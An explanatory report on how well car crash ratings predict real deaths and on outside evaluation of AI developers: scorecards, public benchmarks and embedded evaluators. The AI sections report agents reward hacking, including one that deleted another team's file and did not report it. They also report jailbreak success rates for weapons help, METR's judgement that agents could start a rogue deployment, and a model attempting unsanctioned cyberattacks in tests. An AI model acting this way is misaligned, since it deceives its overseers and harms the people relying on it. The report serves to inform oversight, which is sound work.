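The drivers of the better cars had a 19% lower risk of death, since 1 − (74 ÷ 80) ÷ (77.6 ÷ 68.2) = 0.19. Dividing the cars by a combined score for the head, chest and thighs gave a 26% lower risk, but Kahane had chosen the score's weights to fit these same crashes, which inflates the result. Other ways of dividing the cars gave reductions of between 14% and 24%.

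The thigh readings predicted deaths by themselves, although leg injuries seldom kill. Kahane's explanation was that well-designed cars tend to do well on every measurement, so a reading can indicate a well-designed car without measuring what saves the driver. A carmaker that improved only its thigh readings would presumably save few lives.

Kahane also found no significant difference in risk between cars with exceptionally good scores and cars with average ones. Buyers could use the ratings of that period to avoid bad cars, but had little reason to pick a top-scoring car over an average one.

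Cars improved during the programme's early years. In 241 collisions between a car from 1979–82 and one from 1983–91, drivers of the newer cars had a 22% lower risk of death after the same adjustments. The share of cars with a poor combined score fell from 49% in 1979–82 to 9% in 1987–91. Kahane did not credit the ratings alone, because the law had also begun to require protection that worked without the occupant doing anything.

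Economists David Harless and George Hoffer dealt with differences between drivers in another way. They compared ratings and death rates only within model lines that the same programme had tested more than once, assuming that a model attracts much the same people before and after a redesign. According to VCU News' *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007), both NHTSA's and IIHS's ratings predicted deaths in passenger cars from model years 1987 to 2001. They did not do so for trucks, and trucks with the worst possible rating had lower driver death rates, on average, than trucks with the best. Harless and Hoffer urged caution about the IIHS results because they had few models. Kahane's study can't be used to check the truck results, since it left out trucks, vans and SUVs.

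### What IIHS's grades predict

*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) examined IIHS's original 40% overlap test. It found that in head-on crashes between rated vehicles, drivers of vehicles rated good had 74% lower odds of dying than drivers of vehicles rated poor (confidence limits 28% and 91%). Another comparison, of similar vehicles in two-vehicle crashes, found a 34% reduction, which wasn't statistically significant. Both results favour the better-rated vehicles, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

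The evidence for the side test is stronger. Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, used crashes from 2000 to 2009 and included only vehicles with standard side airbags for the head and torso, so the airbags alone couldn't explain the result. They divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported crashes on the left side, where American drivers sit. Dividing by drivers in crashes rather than by registered cars matters because cars rated good might also have had stability control, which prevents some crashes.

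For every 100,000 such crashes, 92 drivers died in good vehicles, 136 in acceptable ones, 190 in marginal ones and 347 in poor ones. Adjusted for driver age and sex and vehicle type and weight, the risk of death was 70% lower in a good vehicle than in a poor one. The study has two weak points. Only eight of its 72 models had a poor overall rating, and the figures above use a grade calculated for the driver alone. With the published grade, which also covers the back seat, good vehicles still did best and poor ones worst, but marginal vehicles did slightly better than acceptable ones.

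Of the parts of the grade, structural strength was most strongly linked to survival. Mueller, writing about a possible harder side test, cites a later analysis of crashes up to 2016 in which the test measurements themselves correlated with the risk of death. Carmakers could therefore save lives by going beyond the minimum for a good grade. Kahane hadn't been able to show this for frontal crashes.

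The side ratings haven't been shown to predict survival in the back seat. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* examined people in fatal crashes. Among rear passengers on the side that was hit, 58% of those in vehicles rated good died, compared with 55% of those in vehicles rated poor, a difference that chance could easily explain in a group of 172. The study's design is also biased against good cars, because a crash may be missing from the data if the car protected everyone in it.

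The effect is much smaller for IIHS's small overlap test. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. Drivers of vehicles rated acceptable were 11% less likely to die, almost the same reduction as for the top rating.

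IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) notes that federal records don't show which crashes were small overlap, so the 12% reduction is an average over all frontal crashes. If small overlap crashes cause about a quarter of the deaths and the rating makes no difference to the rest, deaths in small overlap crashes would fall by roughly 48%. That figure is a guess, but it shows how an average can hide a large effect on a small group of crashes.

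Most of these studies come from organisations that run or support the ratings. Kahane worked for NHTSA, Lie for the Swedish road administration, and Teoh and Lund for IIHS. Their methods are open and sensible, and Kahane in particular readily pointed out what he hadn't proved. But the less favourable findings, on trucks and on British crashes, came from university economists and from researchers using a government database. Somebody outside the programmes should repeat the work on recent cars.

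### Automatic braking on real roads

Automatic braking is easier to evaluate because there are so many rear-end crashes. Car makers share equipment records through a partnership called PARTS. In 2025, its *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* matched these records with police reports for 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. According to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, automatic braking prevented 46% of rear-end crashes among vehicles from model years 2015–17 and 52% among those from 2021–23. A later PARTS analysis found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries.

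These are large benefits, and the sample is far bigger than any available for crash protection. But the figures compare cars with and without automatic braking, so they can't show whether cars that pass a rating programme's braking test do better on the road than cars that have the technology but fail. The gain of six percentage points between the two periods is also modest, given how much both the tests and the technology changed.

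### Cars strengthened on one side

Crash records take years to build up. A quicker way to catch a car built for the test is to change a detail of the test that shouldn't matter if the design is sound. IIHS did this by moving its small overlap barrier from the driver's side to the passenger's. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) describes tests of seven small SUVs that all had a good rating on the driver's side.

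According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles since 2012 in response to the original driver-side test, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating. Crash tests on the passenger side showed that some makers had strengthened only the driver side.

| SUV | Passenger-side result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Little difference between the sides |
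| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Same structure, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion into the cabin |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

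Small differences between the two sides are not evidence of anything improper, because test results vary and the structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals can brace the driver's side a little. But when engineers took the bumper covers off the RAV4 and the Rogue, they could see different structures on the two sides. This kind of inspection didn't reveal every difference. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides but performed differently, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker metal on one side.

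IIHS was partly responsible for this. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said the institute had encouraged makers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles. Many cars carry no front passenger, so this was a reasonable short-term choice. But more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and a buyer who saw a good rating could not tell that it applied only to the driver's seat.

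For comparison, IIHS also crashed the CR-V and the RAV4 on the passenger's side in the older 40% overlap test, and both would have earned a good rating. The likely reason is that many models sell worldwide, and programmes in countries that drive on the left run the 40% test on that side of the car. IIHS was then the only organisation running the small overlap test, and the RAV4 was weak on the passenger's side only in that test.

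IIHS soon added a passenger-side rating, and by 2023 nearly every vehicle it tested had a good rating on both sides. Makers improved passenger-side protection because IIHS found the weakness and began to grade it, so we can infer little from this case about how they treat conditions that nobody grades.

### Braking outside the scored conditions

Testers can look for the same problem in automatic braking by changing the speed or the angle. The American motoring club AAA did both in *Braking Bad* (2022), when the usual test speeds were 12 and 25 mph. It drove cars toward a stationary target at 30 and 40 mph. It also tested two situations at junctions, one where the car would hit another from the side and one where it turned left across oncoming traffic.

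KBNW News reported that the cars avoided 85% of the rear-end crashes at 30 mph but only 30% at 40 mph, and that they crashed every time at the junctions. The junction results are worrying because the two kinds of junction crash made up 39.2% of deaths in a large group of collisions between two passenger vehicles from 2016 to 2020.

These results aren't good evidence that the cars were designed to the test, though. A car has 78% more kinetic energy at 40 mph than at 30, so some drop in performance is unavoidable. Most cars still stopped in the 30 mph tests, above the scored speeds, which suggests that makers had built in some margin. At junctions, the cars lacked an ability that nobody had asked makers to provide, which is different from having one that works only on a test track.

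Newer cars do better at higher speeds. In AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2024 models avoided every forward collision at speeds up to 35 mph, while models from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51% of them.

AAA tested four 2026 models at junctions. All four prevented collisions in standardized scenarios, but three failed to avoid a crash when another vehicle turned into their path, according to Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026). This looks more like design to the test than the 2022 results did, because the cars could prevent junction collisions but most failed when the scenario changed. However, four cars are too few to generalise from, and the second situation may simply be harder.

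Euro NCAP varies its braking tests as well as its crash simulations. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) combines predictions of a car's performance with verification tests, and adds "robustness layers" to the standard scenarios.

### Falsified tests

Building a car for the test is legal, and buyers get the same car that earned the rating. By contrast, Toyota's subsidiary Daihatsu admitted in 2023 to cheating in the tests that certify cars as legal to sell. For some side crash tests, it had altered the door trim of the test cars, so they no longer matched the cars in showrooms. In other tests, it had set off the airbags with a timer instead of relying on the car's crash sensor.

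These cases broke the law and didn't involve a rating programme. They also call for different safeguards from the RAV4 case. Repeating the official test on a car from a dealer could reveal a special part or a timer. It would not have revealed the RAV4's weakness, because the car would have passed the driver-side test again without either. IIHS had to run a crash that wasn't in its protocol to find that weakness.

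### When every car gets the top grade

As with NHTSA's stars, nearly every vehicle came to earn the top grade in several of IIHS's tests. When IIHS began its side test in 2003, 17% of vehicles earned a good rating. By 2007 more than half did, and in 2010 all did. AutoConnectedCar's *More Vehicles Safer with Collision Mitigation at Higher Speeds* (2025) reports that IIHS ended its first automatic braking test after nearly every vehicle had earned the top grade.

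Uniform top grades could mean that cars have become safe or that makers have designed them to score well on the test. For side crashes, the first explanation is clearly at least partly right. Among vehicles one to three years old, driver deaths in side impacts fell from 22 per million in 2005 to five per million in 2015, although changes in traffic and driving also contributed.

A harder test can show how much of the second explanation is also true. IIHS's newer side barrier weighs 1,900 kg instead of 1,500 kg and hits the car at 60 km/h instead of 50, which gives it 82% more energy. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* covers 20 small SUVs that all had good structure scores in the original test. In the new test, only five scored good or acceptable on every measure in one group of injury measures. The new barrier tends to bend around the pillar between the front and rear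 doors and push the doors in, as the fronts of real SUVs and pickups do. A strong pillar had been enough for a good structure score in the old test, but it didn't stop the new barrier from pushing the doors in.

The harder braking test also revealed differences between vehicles again. The Ford Expedition was rated marginal, and models including the Audi Q7, Chevrolet Tahoe and Nissan Altima did poorly. The earlier improvements were still worthwhile, since the PARTS figures show that older systems prevented nearly half of rear-end crashes.

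Uniform grades also cause trouble for researchers, who need poorly rated cars on the road to compare with good ones, and enough time for crashes to accumulate. In 2012, about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating in the small overlap test and 40% earned a poor one. Eleven years later, when Teoh and Monfort showed that the rating mattered, almost every new vehicle had a good one, so their result can help people choose a used car but not a new one.

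### People outside the car

The studies of frontal and side ratings measure the safety of people inside the car. NHTSA's ratings gave no credit for protecting pedestrians until very recently. Pedestrian deaths rose 51% between 2001 and 2021 while vehicle occupant deaths fell, so pedestrians went from 13% to 22% of the two groups' combined deaths. Occupant deaths were even lower before the pandemic, when NHTSA counted 22,372 in 2019, compared with 26,325 in 2021.

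The ratings didn't cause this rise, and nobody can say how many pedestrians a better programme would have saved, but Swedish evidence suggests that it would have spared some people lasting harm. Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues compared Euro NCAP's pedestrian scores with injuries in Swedish crashes from 2003 to 2010 in *Pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP pedestrian test results*. *The correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP* reports that, on roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h, people hit by a two-star car had a 17% lower average risk of at least slight permanent impairment than people hit by a one-star car. For two increasingly serious levels of impairment, the differences were 26% and 38%.

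Braking for pedestrians should help more, since it can prevent the impact altogether. PARTS found a 9% reduction in single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle. IIHS had earlier found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes. The two figures cover different sets of crashes, so they don't necessarily conflict, but the difference makes it hard to rely on either number alone.

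Both averages also obscure the most important weakness, which is performance in the dark. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* reports 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries overall, but no difference at night on roads without streetlights. Three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so the programme had been giving credit for a system that worked best when people were least likely to be killed.

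After crash records revealed this gap, IIHS added a test in the dark, which is how checking ratings against real crashes should work. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top grade, and more than half got the lowest grade or no credit.

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) revisited the subject. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reported that the systems had improved but still struggled in the dark, and that high-visibility clothing, which people wear so that drivers will see them, sometimes made the systems less likely to detect a pedestrian.

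Pedestrian deaths fell in the first half of 2025 by the largest amount in the 15 years that the Governors Highway Safety Association has tracked them, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). The association's report mentions that automatic braking can improve safety but doesn't attribute the fall to it. Because other traffic deaths also fell, half a year's figures can't establish whether automatic braking contributed.

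### A test that never tracked injuries

Checking a test against real injuries can also give a programme a reason to drop it. A side airbag inflates with great force and could hurt someone leaning against it, especially a child. NHTSA's side air bag out-of-position test measures this danger by placing dummies close to the airbag. Makers may have to submit results for up to 30 positions per vehicle.

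In August 2026, NHTSA proposed to remove the test from its ratings. According to PolicyRisk, the agency's reasons are that the procedures have shown no correlation with real-world injuries and that the results are hard to reproduce. Dropping the test would free money and staff for other work.

The missing correlation could mean that the test never measured a real danger, or that makers designed their airbags to pass it, leaving too few injuries to show a correlation. NHTSA could investigate by comparing injuries from early side airbags, which makers designed before the test, with injuries from later ones. The second complaint is harder to answer, because a test that gives different results for the same airbag can't reliably distinguish safe airbags from dangerous ones.

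## Who rates AI developers from outside, and how

Crash testers can check their ratings against decades of accident records. Organisations that rate AI developers have nothing comparable, and most of them started in the past few years. Some publish scorecards that grade a company's conduct, based mainly on the company's own documents. Some test AI models that anyone can use. Others, with a company's permission, examine models and internal records that the public can't see.

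### How the AI Safety Index grades nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how responsibly nine companies develop and release advanced AI. It came out in July and is the fourth edition since November 2024. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

The institute mainly chose the companies with the most capable models, judged by their rank on 11 April in Arena, a public ranking of AI models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which probably explains why Mistral, the only European company, is on the list. The Chinese company DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time of selection, but the institute kept it for one more edition because DeepSeek was still investing in very advanced systems.

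Staff then collected evidence up to 3 June. Most of it was public: research papers, company policies, news reports, scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the model cards in which developers describe a new model and how they tested it. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey about things companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protections and financial ties to outside testers.

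The staff sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. In the risk assessment domain, reviewers consider whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, lets outsiders test them before release, and rewards people who report weaknesses. The existential safety domain covers how a company plans to keep control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

Seven experts, most of them professors, graded the domains they knew best. They could weight each indicator as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, with an A worth 4 points, a C worth 2 and an F worth 0.

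| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
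| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

Existential safety is the weakest domain overall, and it has the same weight as every other domain. Without it, Anthropic would average about 2.9, a B-.

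The institute seems to round scores down to the next grade. OpenAI was two hundredths of a point short of a C+, and Google DeepMind was a hundredth of a point above a C-. The institute's table gives OpenAI a C, but its text calls the grade a C+ in one place. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them changed one grade by a single step, the company's overall score would move by about 0.01. One or two such changes could therefore have lowered Google DeepMind to a C- or raised OpenAI to a C+. The gap between these companies and the bottom three is far too large for such changes to explain.

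The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed overall, but they differed on how to treat missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

### What a scorecard can't see

The institute's main limitation, which it acknowledges, is that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. It also can't always distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but says little about them. For example, companies rarely disclose what they spend to protect their models from theft, so the institute looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks instead.

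News reports and court cases provide a partial check. Reviewers marked Meta down on whistleblowing because it had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it, even though its written policy looked reasonable. Lawsuits over suicides counted against OpenAI in the current harms domain, although its models did well on safety benchmarks. There tends to be more evidence of this kind about large companies that journalists follow closely.

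The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. They averaged 1.83 points, and the four that didn't answer averaged 0.58. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. The effect of answering can't be very large for every company, since Z.ai answered and finished only a hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

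xAI had answered the survey for earlier editions. This time it didn't, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Its silence may have cost it something, but the reviewers also criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others, including children. That criticism fell under one of two indicators that were new in this edition, which cover serious incidents and military use. Some of the movement since the previous edition in December 2025 may therefore come from what the institute now counts.

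Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. This matters most for existential safety, where there is no agreed standard and reviewers have to judge whether a plan is credible. It also matters for at least one indicator, which credits companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, since a company could have excellent safety practices and still disagree with a ban.

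Mistral made a different objection, telling Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own safety controls. The objection is fair for safeguards that only work when the developer runs the model itself. But a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework, a document that says which risks it will test for and what it will do if it finds them, and Mistral has not published one. It also did badly on the safety benchmarks.

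### Narrower scorecards and conflicting rankings

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, also ranks AI companies, but only on their published safety frameworks. It updated its ranking in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, but its own reviewers did the scoring. Agreement between the two rankings about a framework is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two entirely separate investigations.

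Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, measures how much developers disclose about their models. Disclosure makes outside checks easier, but a company could score well for transparency by describing poor safety practices in detail. The index and SaferAI's ranking can therefore rate the same company quite differently without either being wrong.

Trackers can quickly become outdated. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created another tracker, AI Lab Watch, last updated it in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute still used its record of companies' safety research, but had to add later research and companies that the tracker didn't cover.

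The choice of subject can reverse a ranking even within the AI Safety Index. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- for current harms, well ahead of Meta's D-, mainly because that domain includes benchmark scores and public incidents. For risk assessment, both got an F and Meta got a D+. The current harms grade is more useful to a reader who wants to know how a chatbot behaves today, and the risk assessment grade is more useful to one who wants to know whether a company looks for future dangers.

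### Testing the models themselves

A tester doesn't need a company's cooperation to test a model that the public can use. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, tests a large number of models this way for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run new models through them and publish the results. They keep the test questions private because a developer could train a model on them and raise the model's score without making it safer.

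One of the benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs and editing files. It cheats by finding a way to get credit for a task without doing it properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

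Gray Swan runs each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each scenario variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from Gray Swan with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
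|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan tested 20 models, and the seven that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse.

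These results only partly match the grades in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic has a better overall grade than OpenAI, but OpenAI's best model cheated less than Anthropic's. Google DeepMind came third in the index, yet one of its models had the highest cheating rate. Its models also differ greatly from one another, so a customer can learn little from the company's grade about whether a particular model will cheat.

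An average over 25 scenarios doesn't show whether a model cheats often in one scenario or occasionally in all of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A customer who found the first model's weakness could work around it, but the second model could cheat at almost anything. The lowest scores also rest on very few cases of cheating, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% may mean little.

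Another group of benchmarks measures how often a model helps with chemical or biological weapons when someone tries to get round its safeguards. The score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 51% with the first model and 95% with the second. Real attempts aren't independent, since a person who fails may learn something or keep failing for the same reason, but a low rate per attempt still offers less protection against a persistent attacker than it seems to.

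Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once, so the overall rate depends heavily on who takes part.

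Gray Swan has some ties to the companies it tests. Its results include a version of an Nvidia model that carries Gray Swan's own name, and it credits Meta on the cheating benchmark in its list of changes, which suggests that Meta contributed to the benchmark. Neither fact shows that the scores are biased. But because the questions are private, outsiders can't easily check the scores and have to rely on Gray Swan's independence.

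AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, turns a model's answers to hazardous requests into one of five grades, from poor to excellent. It sets most of the grades by comparison with a group of reference models. A grade is easier for a buyer to understand than a long list of percentages, though it hides any difference between two models with the same grade.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its own capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test may appear to have solved a hard problem when it hasn't. Testers who record only the final score would overestimate the model's ability and might miss the misbehaviour.

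### Evaluators who work inside the company

Public tests can't cover the models that companies use internally and haven't released. To test these, an evaluator needs the company's permission, and the company can set conditions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Each also shared unpublished information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then one for the public.

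The pilot examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. A scorecard based on public documents couldn't have reached this conclusion, because it concerns models and monitoring that the public never sees.

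The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could still redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Before approving the use of its information, any company could also have left the pilot without the report's readers knowing it had taken part.

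METR said openly that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, didn't contest every redaction, and tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. That last choice makes the report a poor substitute for a rating, because readers can't use it to tell which of the four companies best handles the industry-wide danger it describes.

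In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators are supposed to see this information on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. Anthropic looks for evaluators who understand how evaluations can go wrong and don't own shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

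Six METR employees have moved into Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their findings without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. She has some interest in the subject, since Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluations.

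OpenAI announced a similar scheme the following month. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

### What redaction leaves for the reader

A November 2026 report on Anthropic shows how much a right to redact can matter. METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time.

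METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main benchmark gave 1.9, other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

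With a range this wide, the supporting evidence matters a great deal. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, say that redactions had taken place, and list in general terms the evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers know that something important is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it means, and METR itself was quite unsure how to interpret much of it.

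Two weeks before that report came out, the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight (Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*). The November redactions are a good reason to keep asking whether it will.

Cotra (2026), a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model might do well on a test of its behaviour because training has taught it to do well on such tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and wants more of the evidence published so that others can help develop the methods. Even full access to a company wouldn't solve this problem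 by itself, because evaluators would still need to know what to measure.

### Governments as evaluators

Governments also test AI models. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, AISI tested whether it would attack simulated computer systems without permission. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such activity to find out what the model would attempt, so the result is better evidence of the model's tendencies than of the risk from the finished product.

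Publishing a result like this gives the public unwelcome information about a named company's new model, which METR's joint report avoided doing. But a test before release may still come too late if employees are already using the model. In the AI Safety Index, only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

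The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Companies can't opt out of the Act while they sell in the EU, whereas they can decline to renew an agreement with METR.

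### Who pays the evaluators

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were sceptical about outside testing, partly because OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their testers. Other companies said little about whether testers were free to publish.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data, as Bot Mutiny reported. This is a fairly small benefit. METR's dependence on Anthropic's continued cooperation probably matters more, since METR can't do this kind of work without it.

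Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, discloses its funding in unusual detail. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers, has carried out no paid evaluations, and refuses money that would give a funder control over what it publishes. Even so, people at companies it might evaluate provided more than a third of its income. These donors may well want tough evaluations, but Transluce could lose a lot of money if it upset them.

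Transluce wrote the policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that requires evaluators to publish their rules on conflicts of interest. Published rules let readers take a conflict into account, but don't remove it.

### Whether ratings have changed what developers do

There is little evidence so far that a rating has made an AI developer safer. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said more than half of the companies now answer it, though hardly any were interested at first. But Tegmark is praising his own project, and a company can fill in a survey without changing anything else.

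Meta is a more promising case, but it is hard to give the index much of the credit for its changes. The company rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework and running more tests, both of which raise a company's score. But new laws in the EU and several American states also push companies to publish such frameworks, and the institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated theirs as legal deadlines approached.

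Anthropic's decision to let METR's staff work at the company raises the same difficulty. In July, one of the index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Three months later, METR's staff had desks there. In explaining the decision, Anthropic cites its own commitment from September and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It doesn't mention the index.

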